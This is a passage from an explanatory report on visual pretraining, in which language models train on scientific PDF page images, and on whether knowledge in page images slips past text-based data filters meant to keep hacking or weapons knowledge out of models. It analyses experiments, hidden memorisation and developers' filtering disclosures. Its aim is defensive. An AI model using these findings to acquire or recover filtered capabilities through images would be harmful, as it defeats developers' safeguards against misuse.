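The models from PIXEL to MIXAR are small, and most of them learned from clean text rendered by software. In July 2026, a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, tried something closer to what a large developer would do. The researchers applied continued pretraining, which is further pretraining on new data, to finished language models. The new data included a large collection of scientific PDFs. One copy of each model received the PDFs as extracted text, and another received them as page images with no text attached. The copies trained on images did slightly better on text-only science questions.

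The team calls the method visual pretraining. If the result holds, a developer can filter all the text in a training set and the model can still learn science from the page images stored with it. The evidence is more direct than any from the pixel models, but it depends on small score differences and an experiment that lacks an important control.

### From a page to a row of vectors

A program renders each PDF page as a colour image and resizes it to a square. The model's vision encoder works on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and another component merges each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token, which covers 32 by 32 pixels.

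Most of a page is margin and white space. The program treats a patch as blank if its pixels hardly vary and are nearly all white or nearly all black. It drops a visual token if all four of its patches are blank. The remaining tokens keep their order on the page, from left to right and top to bottom.

In a two-column article, this order runs straight across both columns, just as the software that produced "vegetative electron microscopy" did. Reading across columns does less damage here because the model can use every earlier patch on the page to predict the next one, including the line above in the same column.

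A learned linear map then converts each vector to the size the language model uses. The language model processes the sequence of vectors as it would text tokens, and a small two-layer network predicts the next patch's vector from the model's output at each position. The model never predicts across a page boundary, so a sentence that continues on the next page is split in two.

Chai and colleagues had also trained PixelGPT to predict the next patch, but by regression on the patch's pixel values. The Shanghai team's model instead predicts the vector that the vision encoder computes for that patch. The encoder stays frozen, so the targets don't change during training.

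No step in this process produces characters, so a text filter has nothing to read.

### Scoring a guess

The model's guess will never match the true vector exactly, so the training loss measures whether the guess is closer to the right patch than to other patches. Call the guess made at position i ûᵢ, and the true next vector at that position uᵢ. For every pair of positions i and j in a batch, the program computes

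sᵢⱼ = cos(ûᵢ, uⱼ) / τ

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The temperature τ, set to 0.07, magnifies small differences. The program then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The sum runs over all the true vectors in the batch, so pᵢⱼ is the probability that the model assigns to patch j being the one that comes next at position i. The right answer is patch i itself, and the visual loss is the average penalty for doubting it:

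Lᵥ = −(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢᵢ

N is the number of guesses in the batch. Suppose the batch holds three patches, and one guess has a similarity of 0.8 with the right patch and 0.3 and 0.1 with the others. The right patch gets a probability of over 99.9 per cent, and the loss is about 0.001. If the similarities are instead 0.5, 0.45 and 0.1, the probability falls to 67 per cent and the loss rises to 0.4.

The complete objective adds the ordinary text loss:

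L = λₜ Lₜ + λᵥ Lᵥ

Lₜ is the usual penalty for mispredicting the next text token, and λₜ and λᵥ are fixed weights on each part of the loss. In the main runs on Qwen 3.5, a model family from Alibaba, λᵥ was 0.1. Every training step used one batch of text and one of page images, and both updated the same language model.

Like PIXEL's training, this objective rewards knowledge, because a model that can work out the next word can produce a vector closer to the patch showing that word than to the thousands of other patches in the batch. This works only if the encoder's vectors differ according to the words in the patch. They do for Qwen 3.5, because the encoder comes from an already trained Qwen model that had learned to read pictures. That earlier training included text, although the pages in this experiment had no transcripts.

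The next patch of a page image does not always contain the next word of the text. The page images took a quarter as many tokens as the extracted text, so a visual token stands for about four text tokens on average, or some 17 characters of prose. Fitting those into a patch of 32 by 32 pixels would require tiny letters, and the patch would include parts of two or three lines. Ordinary paragraphs are probably less crowded, because the extraction program writes formulas and tables as long codes, which inflates the text count.

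### The same PDFs in two forms

In the comparison, the text arm trained on about 80 billion text tokens, which a program called MinerU2.5 extracted from the PDFs. The visual arm trained on the same pages as about 20 billion visual tokens. Both arms started from the same model, used the same training recipe, and also trained on the same ordinary text, about 100 billion tokens. Both then went through the same supervised fine-tuning to learn to answer questions.

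| | Text arm | Visual arm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 100 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Scientific PDFs | 80 billion text tokens | 20 billion visual tokens |
| Total | 180 billion | 120 billion |
| Tokens that a text filter could check | 180 billion | 100 billion |

A text filter run on the visual arm would have covered five sixths of the tokens but a much smaller share of the content, because the 20 billion visual tokens replace 80 billion tokens of scientific writing. In this experiment the team had transcripts of every page and could have used them for filtering. A developer who adopts visual pretraining to skip extraction would have no transcripts to filter. The laboratory has already used visual pretraining in a released model, Intern-S2-Preview.

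The training took a modest amount of compute. Continued pretraining of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for any one token, took roughly 36 hours on 128 accelerators, and fine-tuning took 10 more hours. The other main runs took between a day and a half and three days.

### Scores on text-only questions

The team repeated the comparison on four base models, including Qwen and Llama models, and the visual arm consistently did better than the text arm. GPQA has very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions on many subjects, and AIME is an American school mathematics competition. The model received all of these questions as text. The last three rows of the table come from a separate comparison that started from a weaker GPQA score.

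| Test | Base model | Text arm | Visual arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Qwen 3.5 | 77.84% | 76.24% | 79.29% |
| GPQA, separate comparison | 69.57% | 74.94% | 75.95% |
| MMLU-Pro, separate comparison | 79.86% | 81.32% | 81.69% |
| AIME 2025, separate comparison | 74.90% | 74.48% | 76.98% |

The commonly used version of GPQA, Diamond, has only 198 questions. The team labels its GPQA score "average pass@8", which can mean either the average over eight attempts or the share of questions solved at least once in eight attempts. Five of the six GPQA scores in the table equal a whole number of correct answers out of 1,584 (8 × 198), so they are almost certainly averages over eight attempts at the Diamond questions.

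The 3.05-point gap between the two Qwen 3.5 arms therefore amounts to about six questions, and the visual arm's lead over the base model to about three. Eight attempts reduce the effect of luck in a model's answers, but not in the selection of the 198 questions. If the two models' success rates on a question typically differ by 25 points in either direction, the selection of questions alone would produce a gap of three points or more nearly one time in ten, even between models that are equally good on average. Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty.

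The other gaps between the arms are no more reliable. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the 2.5-point gap is less than one problem. On MMLU-Pro, the arms differ by about 45 questions in 12,000, which could also be due to chance.

The visual arm scored higher across different base models and tests, which suggests a real effect, since by luck alone the text arm would have scored higher some of the time. But these results are not independent, because the models trained on the same PDFs and answered the same questions. The scaling results are stronger evidence, because the gain rose steadily as the team trained on more visual tokens, and a lucky draw of test questions would not produce that. Together, the results make it likely that the visual arm did at least as well as the text arm, but leave open whether it did better.

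### The arm that is missing

A developer who filters text needs to know whether the visual arm learned anything at all from the pages, and which arm performed better matters little. The experiment is less informative about the first question than the second.

Both arms trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text that the base model had not received in this form. When the visual arm beats the base model, that text may account for some of the improvement. A third arm trained on the ordinary text without any PDFs would show how much, but the design does not include one.

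With Qwen 3.5, the text arm finished 1.6 points below the base model, so 180 billion tokens of text, including the science, appear not to have helped it on GPQA. Perhaps the extraction program garbled formulas and this did harm. In that case, the visual arm could have beaten the text arm only because it never received the garbled text. If a model trained on only the ordinary text had also scored 79, the page images would have added nothing.

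In the separate comparison, the text arm gained 5.4 points on GPQA over the base model and the visual arm gained 6.4. PDFs and ordinary text could both have contributed to those gains, and their contributions cannot be separated using the table.

The printed training settings raise another doubt. The Qwen 3.5 runs lasted 12,000 steps, with 1,024 text sequences of 32,768 tokens in each step. That is about 400 billion text tokens, far more than either arm's stated budget, so either the models went through their data several times or the batch size counts something smaller than a full sequence. If both arms ran for the same number of text steps, the text arm spent nearly half of them on PDF text, while the visual arm spent all of them on ordinary text and so got about 1.8 times as much training on it.

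The strongest evidence against these objections is that the gain grows with the number of visual tokens. The ordinary text stays the same in every run, so it cannot explain that growth. But the growth shows only that training on page images helped, not that the model learned facts from the pages.

The base models had already learned a great deal of science from text, and Qwen 3.5 answered more than three quarters of the GPQA questions correctly before it saw any of these pages. Further training on scientific pages may mostly have made that knowledge easier to use. If a developer has filtered a subject out of the text, the model has no earlier knowledge of it to build on. None of the team's tests covers a fact that appears only in the page images.

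The researchers describe the method as a complement to text pretraining, not a replacement. They suggest that future models might train mainly on visual data, with only a little text to connect images to language. A text filter would then cover only a small part of the training data.

### Where images and text tie

*Exploring Visual Pretraining for Learning Language Intelligence* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, describes an earlier version of the idea, called MAPLE. MAPLE also makes the model rebuild the picture of the page. A decoder turns the language model's predictions back into pixels, and training penalises the difference from the original. Zhao and colleagues report that MAPLE beat text-only pretraining by up to 40.2 per cent, in relative terms, on the average of four mathematics tests.

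Relative gains look large when scores are low. One model with 1.8 billion parameters went from 3.33 to 10 per cent on the 2024 AIME after visual pretraining and fine-tuning, or from one problem in 30 to three. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, rose from 31.2 to 45.4 per cent, but only after training on a large additional set of multidisciplinary data, and there is no equivalent result for a text-trained model.

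Zhao and colleagues also ran a control in which the page images contained the same information as the text, with no added figures or layout. The image-trained model closely tracked the text-trained one on two sets of difficult mathematics problems. With real PDF pages, the image-trained model did best. The gains from image training therefore seem to come from information that text extraction discards. The July experiment also suggests this, since on test questions that include a picture, the visual arm gained most where figures, equations and tables held more of the evidence.

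For a developer who filters text, the tie is more worrying than the win. If the image-trained model keeps up with the text-trained one on pages of nothing but typeset writing, it may be learning as much from the shapes of the letters as it would from the characters. The tie could also mean that neither form of the pages taught the model much and that both scores reflect its other training. On the graduate-level problems, the control came close to the model trained on real pages, which the researchers attribute to training repeatedly on a small corpus.

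The Shanghai team tried adding a decoder that rebuilds the page to the July method as well. The decoder added about 300 million parameters and made training take 1.4 times as long. The GPQA score was 75.44 per cent with the decoder and 75.95 without it, and the MMLU-Pro score was 81.87 with it and 81.69 without. Since the scores hardly changed, the team left the decoder out of the main method.

### Page images and their transcripts inside the model

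The Shanghai team also tested whether the model represents a page image the same way as the page's text. They ran 100 held-out scientific pages through the model, once as images and once as extracted text, and averaged the last-layer vectors to get one vector for each page in each form.

| Measure, over 100 pages | Before | After visual pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of a page image and its own text | 0.63 | 0.91 |
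| Distance between the average image and the average text | 1.67 | 0.66 |
| Pages with the same nearest neighbour in both forms | 14% | 31% |
| Page images matched to the correct text out of 100 | 64% | 99% |

The first two measures could improve without the model relating any particular page to its text. If all the image vectors moved towards all the text vectors, every pair would become more similar, whether or not the image and text came from the same page. The third measure avoids this problem by counting the pages whose most similar page is the same whether images or text are compared. That count more than doubled, but the most similar page still differs for 69 of the 100 pages.

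In the matching test, the researchers measured, for each page image, how much easier each candidate text became to predict once the model had the image, and picked the text that gained most. The "before" figure for this test comes from the text-trained model, which often failed because a few texts scored well with almost any image. Visual pretraining nearly removed that tendency.

The improvement is striking because this training included no pairs of pages and transcripts. It may be how something learned from pixels reaches a typed answer. But the test supplies both the page and the text, so a model can pass by reading the page well, without remembering anything. The same is true of the PIXEL tests that came with a passage.

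### Better scores without new facts

Training on images can make a language model better at working with text, even when the model learns nothing about the subject from the images. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a text puzzle. The model received a list of coloured shapes, such as "red circle, green triangle", then a list matching each shape to an item, and had to name the item that went with a given colour. It solved puzzles of up to eight shapes perfectly but averaged 37.2 per cent on longer ones.

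The researchers then trained the model on the same puzzles with pictures of the shapes instead of words, and then on a mixture of both, still with no more than eight shapes. Its average on the longer text puzzles rose to 69.5 per cent. The model had at first relied on each word's position in the list, a shortcut that fails when the list grows. Pictures made positions unreliable, so the model switched to matching by content and kept doing so when it was given text again.

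Pictures take up many tokens, so the model may have improved only because it got used to longer inputs. Buzeta and colleagues tested this by padding the text puzzles with meaningless tokens. That raised the average to 57.5 per cent, so length explains only part of the improvement.

The same could have happened in the visual arm. The visual arm led the text arm by more on AIME than on MMLU-Pro, even though AIME problems require no facts from scientific papers. AIME is a small test, but the result is as consistent with a model that handles information better as with one that knows more.

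Even images with no content can help a model learn to predict text. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, a study from Meta, Han, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 50 billion text tokens and 50 billion image tokens, and varied the kind of image. Compared with training on the text alone, adding plain single-colour backgrounds lowered perplexity by 0.211, and adding random noise lowered it by 0.183. Lower perplexity means better text prediction. Adding video raised perplexity by 0.052, and adding ordinary photographs raised it by 0.075.

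A single-colour image contains no knowledge, so the improvement must come from some effect on training itself. The models in that study were learning to generate images, which differs from predicting the next patch's vector, and changes in perplexity don't directly measure performance on GPQA. Still, the result shows that higher scores after adding images are weak evidence that the model learned what was in them. A visual arm trained on scrambled pages, with the same amount of ink and no legible words, would have tested whether the gains came from the pages' content.

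Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Seeing Helps Reasoning in Language Models* that previous studies often found that simply adding images to training doesn't help a language model and can harm it. They instead added a training objective that pulls a language model's internal vectors towards those of a vision model, which improved several families of language models. Visual pretraining also brought the vectors for images and text closer together, which may be another source of improvement that doesn't depend on particular facts.

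### Facts that exist only in pictures

Testing whether a model can learn facts from images requires facts that were not in its training text, and the simplest way to get them is to make them up. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, invented 350 facts about a fictional world, such as the number on a player's jersey or the title on the cover of a book. They illustrated each fact in about 25 pictures and trained three image-generating models to produce the pictures from prompts. The prompt "Generate an image of Arvenbrock's jersey" names the player, but only the picture shows the number 10. The researchers then asked the models in text what number was on the jersey.

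| | Guessing | BAGEL | GLM-Omni | SenseNova-U1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All facts, answered in text | 16.0% | 8.9% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| All facts, drawn correctly | | 31.4% | 54.0% | 61.1% |
| Jersey numbers, answered in text | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Jersey numbers, drawn correctly | | 4% | 72% | 88% |
| Book titles, answered in text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Book titles, drawn correctly | | 36% | 16% | 78% |

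The book titles are the closest thing here to a scanned page, because their words exist only as pixels. SenseNova-U1 could print the right title on the right cover in 78 per cent of its pictures but never gave one correctly in text, so it had the information in some form but could not put it into words. SenseNova-U1 was the only model to beat guessing overall, and most of its lead came from questions about which of two countries on a map was larger, where it got 34 out of 50 right.

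Li and colleagues then trained the models on typed questions and answers about half of the facts and tested them on the other half. This raised the average score for BAGEL and SenseNova-U1, mainly on shapes and sizes. When the training answers also included a generated picture as a step in the reasoning, all three models improved on average, and GLM-Omni reached 26.9 per cent. Letting GLM-Omni draw the picture before answering raised its score on jersey numbers from 0 to 36 per cent. Scores on book titles stayed at zero throughout.

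These results are evidence against the idea that models can easily use text seen only as pixels to answer typed questions, but the training differed a good deal from visual pretraining. Li and colleagues trained models to draw from a prompt, for at most 4,000 steps on 8,552 pictures. The visual arm trained on billions of visual tokens from real papers, where the same fact may appear on many pages, in different words and alongside other facts that explain it. Its later fine-tuning also gave it practice answering typed questions, much as Li and colleagues' additional training did for their models.

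Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, found more transfer with an easier test. They invented 100 people, trained Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to name each one from pictures, and then asked it to name them from written descriptions. It succeeded fairly often, though always less often than with new pictures of the same people. Larger models and more varied pictures improved both scores but did not narrow the gap in proportion. Adding captioned pictures of similar people did narrow it, while adding ordinary captioned photographs did not. The model had received the names as text, so it only had to transfer the link between name and appearance from pictures to words. Learning a fact from a page image requires more, because the model receives the words themselves only as pixels.

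A model can also learn something from images that it cannot yet use to answer questions. Han and colleagues removed a colour or shape from all the questions and captions in a synthetic training set but left it in the pictures that the model learned to generate. At first the model did no better on questions about that colour or shape than a model trained without any examples of it. When the researchers then trained both models on data that included it, the first learned faster, and its accuracy averaged 13 to 27 points higher over 2,000 steps.

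This matters for the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models, where they measured safety by how much further training an attacker needed. If page images on a filtered subject have the same effect as Han and colleagues' pictures, a model trained on those pages could score at chance on text-only questions at release and still need much less training to recover the subject than a model that never received them.

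## Recognising words in an image and using them

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* that models did better on text-only questions after training on page images. This seems surprising because, in other experiments, some models could copy out the text in an image but answered questions about it badly, and others could draw a picture from memory but not describe it.

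Some of these experiments test reading by supplying the image with the question, and others test memory by asking the question without the image. Developers who filter training data care mainly about memory, but a model that makes poor use of a page it is shown may also learn less from that page in training.

### Answering from an image and from its transcript

Developers sometimes turn long documents into images because a page image can take fewer tokens than its text. In *VLMs Read Aloud*, Shi (2026) tested whether models can use the words in such images as well as they can recognise them.

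Shi took 300 questions from three question-answering datasets and kept only the passages needed to answer them, so the models did not have to search for relevant text. A program rendered the passages as images with letters about 6 pixels tall, then enlarged the images to make versions with letters 9, 15 and 24 pixels tall. Enlarging adds no detail, but it gives the model more visual tokens per letter.

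Each model answered every question from the original text, from the image, and from its own transcript of the image without the image. Shi counted an answer as recognised if it appeared word for word in a second transcript, which the model made with a different prompt. The "read–use gap" is the model's accuracy from its transcript minus its accuracy from the image, counting only questions whose answers were recognised. The table gives results for 15-pixel letters.

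| Model | Answers recognised | Accuracy from original text | From own transcript | From image | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 62% | 57.0% | 52.7% | 41.4% | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84% | 70.8% | 66.4% | 55.7% | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88% | 74.6% | 73.5% | 59.5% | 14.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 58.9% | 7.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 65% | 80.6% | 68.4% | 69.9% | −1.5 |
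| GPT-6.1 | 93% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 72.6% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 4 | 98% | 85.2% | 81.8% | 84.1% | −2.3 |

All six open models that answer without first reasoning had gaps of 7 to 14 points. Larger Qwen models recognised more of the text but were no better at using it. Enlarging the letters to 24 pixels cut the gap for Qwen3-VL-8B to 3.8 points but required 2.6 times as many visual tokens. GPT-6.1 and Gemini 4 answered only 90 of the questions, too few to tell their small gaps from zero.

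Misreading does not explain the gap. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered wrongly from the image, it usually gave another name or number from the same passage, and 71 per cent of its wrong answers appeared word for word in its own transcript. Prior knowledge does not explain the gap either. On invented records that gave people random passwords, cities and pets, the model scored 98.4 per cent from its transcript and 83.0 per cent from the image.

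Shi argues that a model uses printed words well only after it has put them into text. Models that write out their reasoning before answering had little or no gap, and in the two that Shi examined, 87 to 88 per cent of the reasoning quoted the passage. When Shi made these two skip the reasoning, their gaps rose from −1.5 to 11.2 points and from 6.0 to 13.1. Shi also gave the models back pieces of their reasoning. Pieces that contained the answer restored 58 to 97 per cent of the benefit, while the others restored almost none.

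A second set of measurements suggests why. Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers, and Shi blocked access to the image at one layer after another to find where the answer depends on it. The answer draws on the image mainly between layers 14 and 30. The printed words can be decoded from the visual tokens only from layer 24 onward, and most clearly after layer 30. The model therefore takes about 81 per cent of what it uses from the image before it has turned the shapes into words. Typed text has no such delay because it enters the model as words.

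The timing is consistent with the gap, but when Shi changed the timing by copying the later, more word-like vectors into earlier layers, accuracy fell. The correct answer was also just as easy to decode from the visual tokens when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. The reasoning experiments are better evidence because changing one thing in them opened or closed the gap.

The gap also depends on the page's resolution. On pages from real documents where the evidence was text, Qwen3-VL-8B had no gap at 144 dots per inch, a gap of 7.2 points at 72, and 25.8 points at 48. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), a study of passages that conflict with what a model has learned, also found that models transcribed passages shown as images almost perfectly but used them differently from the same passages given as text.

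### Sixteen pages with and without their text

Answering questions about a real document also requires searching it. In *Found but Not Read*, Xia, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,173 PDFs with a text layer. For each PDF, they wrote one question that needs a single passage and one that needs two passages from different pages. A search program picked 16 pages per question and found all the necessary pages for 2,344 of the 2,346 questions.

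Each model answered once from the 16 page images alone and once from the same images plus 16 short blocks of text from those pages, chosen because their words matched the question. All of the added text was already on the pages, so any improvement comes from information the model had received but not used.

Xia and colleagues tested six models with text from the PDFs' own text layers, using 400 questions of each kind. All six improved on both kinds. Four Qwen models gained 19 to 36 points. LLaVA-OneVision and Idefics3 gained 29 to 61 points, but their gains are not comparable because they had to work from less detailed images to fit 16 pages in. Among the three Qwen3-VL models, the gain on single-passage questions shrank from 36 points at 2 billion parameters to 23 at 8 billion.

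In tests of the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on the full set of questions, text from OCR helped about half as much as the PDF's own text. On single-passage questions, OCR text raised accuracy from 35.0 to 50.6 per cent, while the PDF's own text raised it to 69.1. On two-passage questions, OCR text raised accuracy from 15.3 to 28.7 per cent, about half the gain from the PDF's own text. The OCR program returned plenty of text but often damaged the passage that held the answer. On average, the best OCR block contained 76 per cent of that passage.

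This test favours the text layer, because the researchers generated the questions and answers from excerpts of the documents' text. On another set of documents, where much of the evidence is in charts and figures, the added text raised accuracy by 8.5 points on questions about text but lowered it by 4.6 points on questions about charts and figures.

The researchers then replaced the OCR blocks with pictures of the same blocks, cut from the page images at the same sharpness. These crops gave 87 to 92 per cent of the gain that the text had given. Drawing red boxes around the blocks on the full pages gave no gain. Evidently the model could read the passages but not find them among 16 dense pages.

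This weakness differs from the one Shi measured. Shi's models were given only the relevant passage and still did better when it was text than when it was an image. Xia and colleagues' model did nearly as well with images as with text once someone had cropped the images to the relevant part. Both weaknesses probably affect a model that has to answer from a long scanned report.

### Pictures a model can draw but not describe

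In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-5's memory of the American cinema posters for nine famous films. They asked it to draw the posters, with web search excluded, and in separate conversations to describe them in words. Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, turned the details of each poster into a checklist and graded both versions, and the researchers corrected the results by hand.

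The drawings failed about 6 per cent of the checks and the descriptions 45 per cent. The drawn poster for the second Harry Potter film was nearly perfect. The description gave Harry a wand instead of a sword and added Dumbledore, Snape, Malfoy and a phoenix, none of which are on the poster.

Some of the researchers' choices made the contrast larger. They picked posters that the model had memorised well, kept the better drawing when it produced several, and left out other image generators that could not reproduce the posters. Their checklists also included the invented details that the grader had found, almost all of them from the descriptions. Without those entries, the descriptions still fail 35 per cent of the checks and the drawings 5 per cent, in the one grading run for which the researchers give full counts.

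Nobody outside OpenAI knows how ChatGPT-5 is built, so the researchers repeated the test on Janus-Pro and Harmon, two small open models that generate both text and images. They made 600 portraits of fictional people and trained the models to draw each person from their name. The models drew the right eyes, hair and accessories most of the time. On multiple-choice questions about what the same people looked like, they scored barely above the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

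In another experiment, the researchers invented words for shapes, colours, patterns and positions, such as "leamasifer" for a triangle. The models could draw combinations they had never trained on, so they had learned what each word meant in a picture. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97 per cent of its drawings but did worse than chance when asked which position a word stood for. Training had changed only the language part of each model, so the knowledge was stored in the same network that failed to express it in text.

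Models can also fail in opposite ways on reading tests and memory tests. Aerni and colleagues note that models given both a picture and text often rely too much on the text. In their own tests, the model had learned the picture well but failed on the text.

### What carries over to training

A gap of 10.7 points matters to someone building a document assistant, but it offers little protection to someone relying on the gap for safety. Qwen3-VL-8B still gave about 84 per cent as many correct answers from the image as from its transcript. If training lost the same share of what is on a page, most of the content would still reach the model. No experiment has measured the share lost in training. It may differ from the share lost in a reading test, because a test requires the model to read the right words once, while in training it can meet the same fact on many pages.

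Letter size could matter more than the gap itself. In the Shanghai pages used for visual pretraining, each visual token stood for about four tokens of extracted text. By a rough calculation, the ratio is about ten for Shi's smallest letters and about four and a half for the 9-pixel letters, which come closest to the Shanghai pages. At 9 pixels, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised only about half of the answers, compared with 86 per cent at 15 pixels. The Shanghai pages were probably easier to read than this implies, because they were not enlarged from a smaller picture and formulas inflated the count of extracted text.

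Zhang and colleagues also found that lowering the resolution of the pages hardly reduced the benefit of visual pretraining. This is easier to explain if much of the gain came from something other than exact wording, since models learning facts from the printed words should have learned less from less legible pages. However, lower resolution also lets more pages fit into each training step, which may have made up for the loss.

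Shi and Xia and colleagues ask for a particular phrase from a particular passage, but visual pretraining improved scores on questions that test scientific reasoning. A model can do better on those without remembering any one page. *See the Text* (2025) similarly reports that a small Qwen model improved more on five text-only benchmarks after fine-tuning on instructions drawn as images than after fine-tuning on typed instructions. This is also a gain in general ability, and there is no reason to expect it to shrink because the model is bad at finding one sentence among 16 pages.

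The training data also differ. Aerni and colleagues' portraits and posters link a name to an appearance that hardly anyone describes in writing. They suggest that this is the cause, since websites usually follow a film's title with its poster rather than a description of the poster. A page of prose has both the subject and the fact in words, and predicting the next patch gives the model practice in going from one to the other. The Shanghai models had also already learned much of the science from text, so a subject that a developer had filtered out of the text would be more like the portraits.

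Differences between the models explain less. ChatGPT-5, a leading model, failed to describe the posters, and Shi found that the gap did not narrow as models grew from 2 to 32 billion parameters. The way a model answers may matter more. The Shanghai models reasoned step by step in the text-only tests, and Shi's results suggest that writing things out makes them usable. Practice with typed answers seems to help less with printed words. The models that Li and colleagues trained could give 76 to 96 per cent of the invented book titles they had practised in text, but none of the others.

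A model can also retain traces of printed text that questioning does not reveal. In their work with invented people, Wen and colleagues taught a model to name the person in each training picture, and also printed an unrelated three-digit number on the picture. After 100 passes through the data, the model was slightly better at naming people when the picture carried its original number than when it carried somebody else's. The difference was enough to tell the two cases apart about 70 per cent of the time. Attempts to make the model state the numbers almost always failed, so a developer who tested it only with typed questions would have concluded that it had not memorised them.

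## What developers report filtering, and what checking page images would take

Typed questions can miss what a model has memorised from pictures, so a developer who wants to keep a subject out of a model needs to check the page images before training. Moonshot and OpenAI, whose models accept pictures, have both publicly described the data they remove. Moonshot's statement concerns hacking, while OpenAI's is broader but vaguer.

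### Moonshot's cut in hacking data

In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, but kept general coding material. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

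Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts and gave both versions the same test. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test as a set of recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses. The scores come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

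| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. They also left it scoring below DeepSeek's model, which the uncut version would have outscored. But the uncut version scored 57.2 points higher than K3 and the released version 47.7 points higher, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

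This may be partly because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The model also gets the source code in the test, so it can look for the flaw there without having read about it. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered biology questions well when given the relevant abstract.

Moonshot AI also filtered late in training. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, and Maier reports that the company removed the security data from reinforcement learning and from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training on tasks. These cuts therefore did not remove whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. NVIDIA's page for K3 notes that the original model card does not disclose the pretraining datasets. The 9.5-point drop thus measures the effect of later filtering, and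 filtering the pretraining data might have had a larger effect.

Images could matter here because the Kimi models read them well. Maier writes that Moonshot reports a score of 64.4, the best of any model, on a financial analysis test that uses scanned documents. Screenshots are also a common way to share information about software, as the pictures from Ask Ubuntu suggest. If Moonshot's filter removed whole documents, it removed the screenshots in a hacking tutorial along with the text. But a screenshot with only a vague caption could have stayed in the training set. AsiaOne, Constantin and Maier do not mention whether Moonshot searched the words in pictures.

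### OpenAI's statements on images and safety

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion text tokens and more than 1 billion images, and includes "text-bearing images" in its description of the corpus. It lists academic and patent repositories and document-hosting services among the most relevant crawled sources. Such sites also rank high in FinePDFs, so some of the images may well be pages of technical documents, though OpenAI does not give the share.

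OpenAI states that it filtered the images for quality and safety, but it does not define safety. It is more specific about content that is illegal under EU law, for which its measures may include keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers. Hash-matching compares a short fingerprint of each file with fingerprints of known illegal files, so it finds only files that somebody has already listed. It is a common way to find images of child sexual abuse, because investigators can share the fingerprints without sharing the pictures.

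Screening for abuse images should not count as evidence that a developer screens for dangerous knowledge. A nudity classifier detects bodies, and a page of text contains none. A scanned virology paper is also usually legal to own and publish, so a rule against illegal content would let it through. The summary has a section on removing illegal content and an optional box for other information about data processing, which OpenAI marked "N/A". It does not mention OCR or knowledge about weapons. OpenAI may still filter for such knowledge, since the word "safety" could cover it.

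OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has less about the data. OpenAI states in one sentence that it filtered the data, including to reduce personal information. It described "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks" in the card for GPT-5.6, an earlier model, and also mentioned safety classifiers in the card for GPT-5.2. The shorter wording for Astra does not show that OpenAI now filters less.

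Most of the Astra card deals with controls on the finished model. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, sets stricter limits for suspicious users and monitors use automatically. It can do this because the model runs on OpenAI's own systems. Moonshot loses that control once people download the weights, which gives it a stronger reason to remove material before training.

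OpenAI also tested Astra with forbidden requests that combine text and pictures, and measured how often the response was safe. A model can pass such a test by refusing, even if it learned the dangerous material from page images.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic were much more specific about weapons knowledge, but they described an experiment with text classifiers. A developer could extend that work to page images in several ways.

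### Reading the page first

The most direct method is to run OCR on every page image and pass the transcript to a text filter. The tools for this already exist, including classifiers that experts have helped to train. However, OCR errors are more serious here than when a developer trains on the OCR text itself, because a paragraph that the OCR program drops is still in the image the model trains on.

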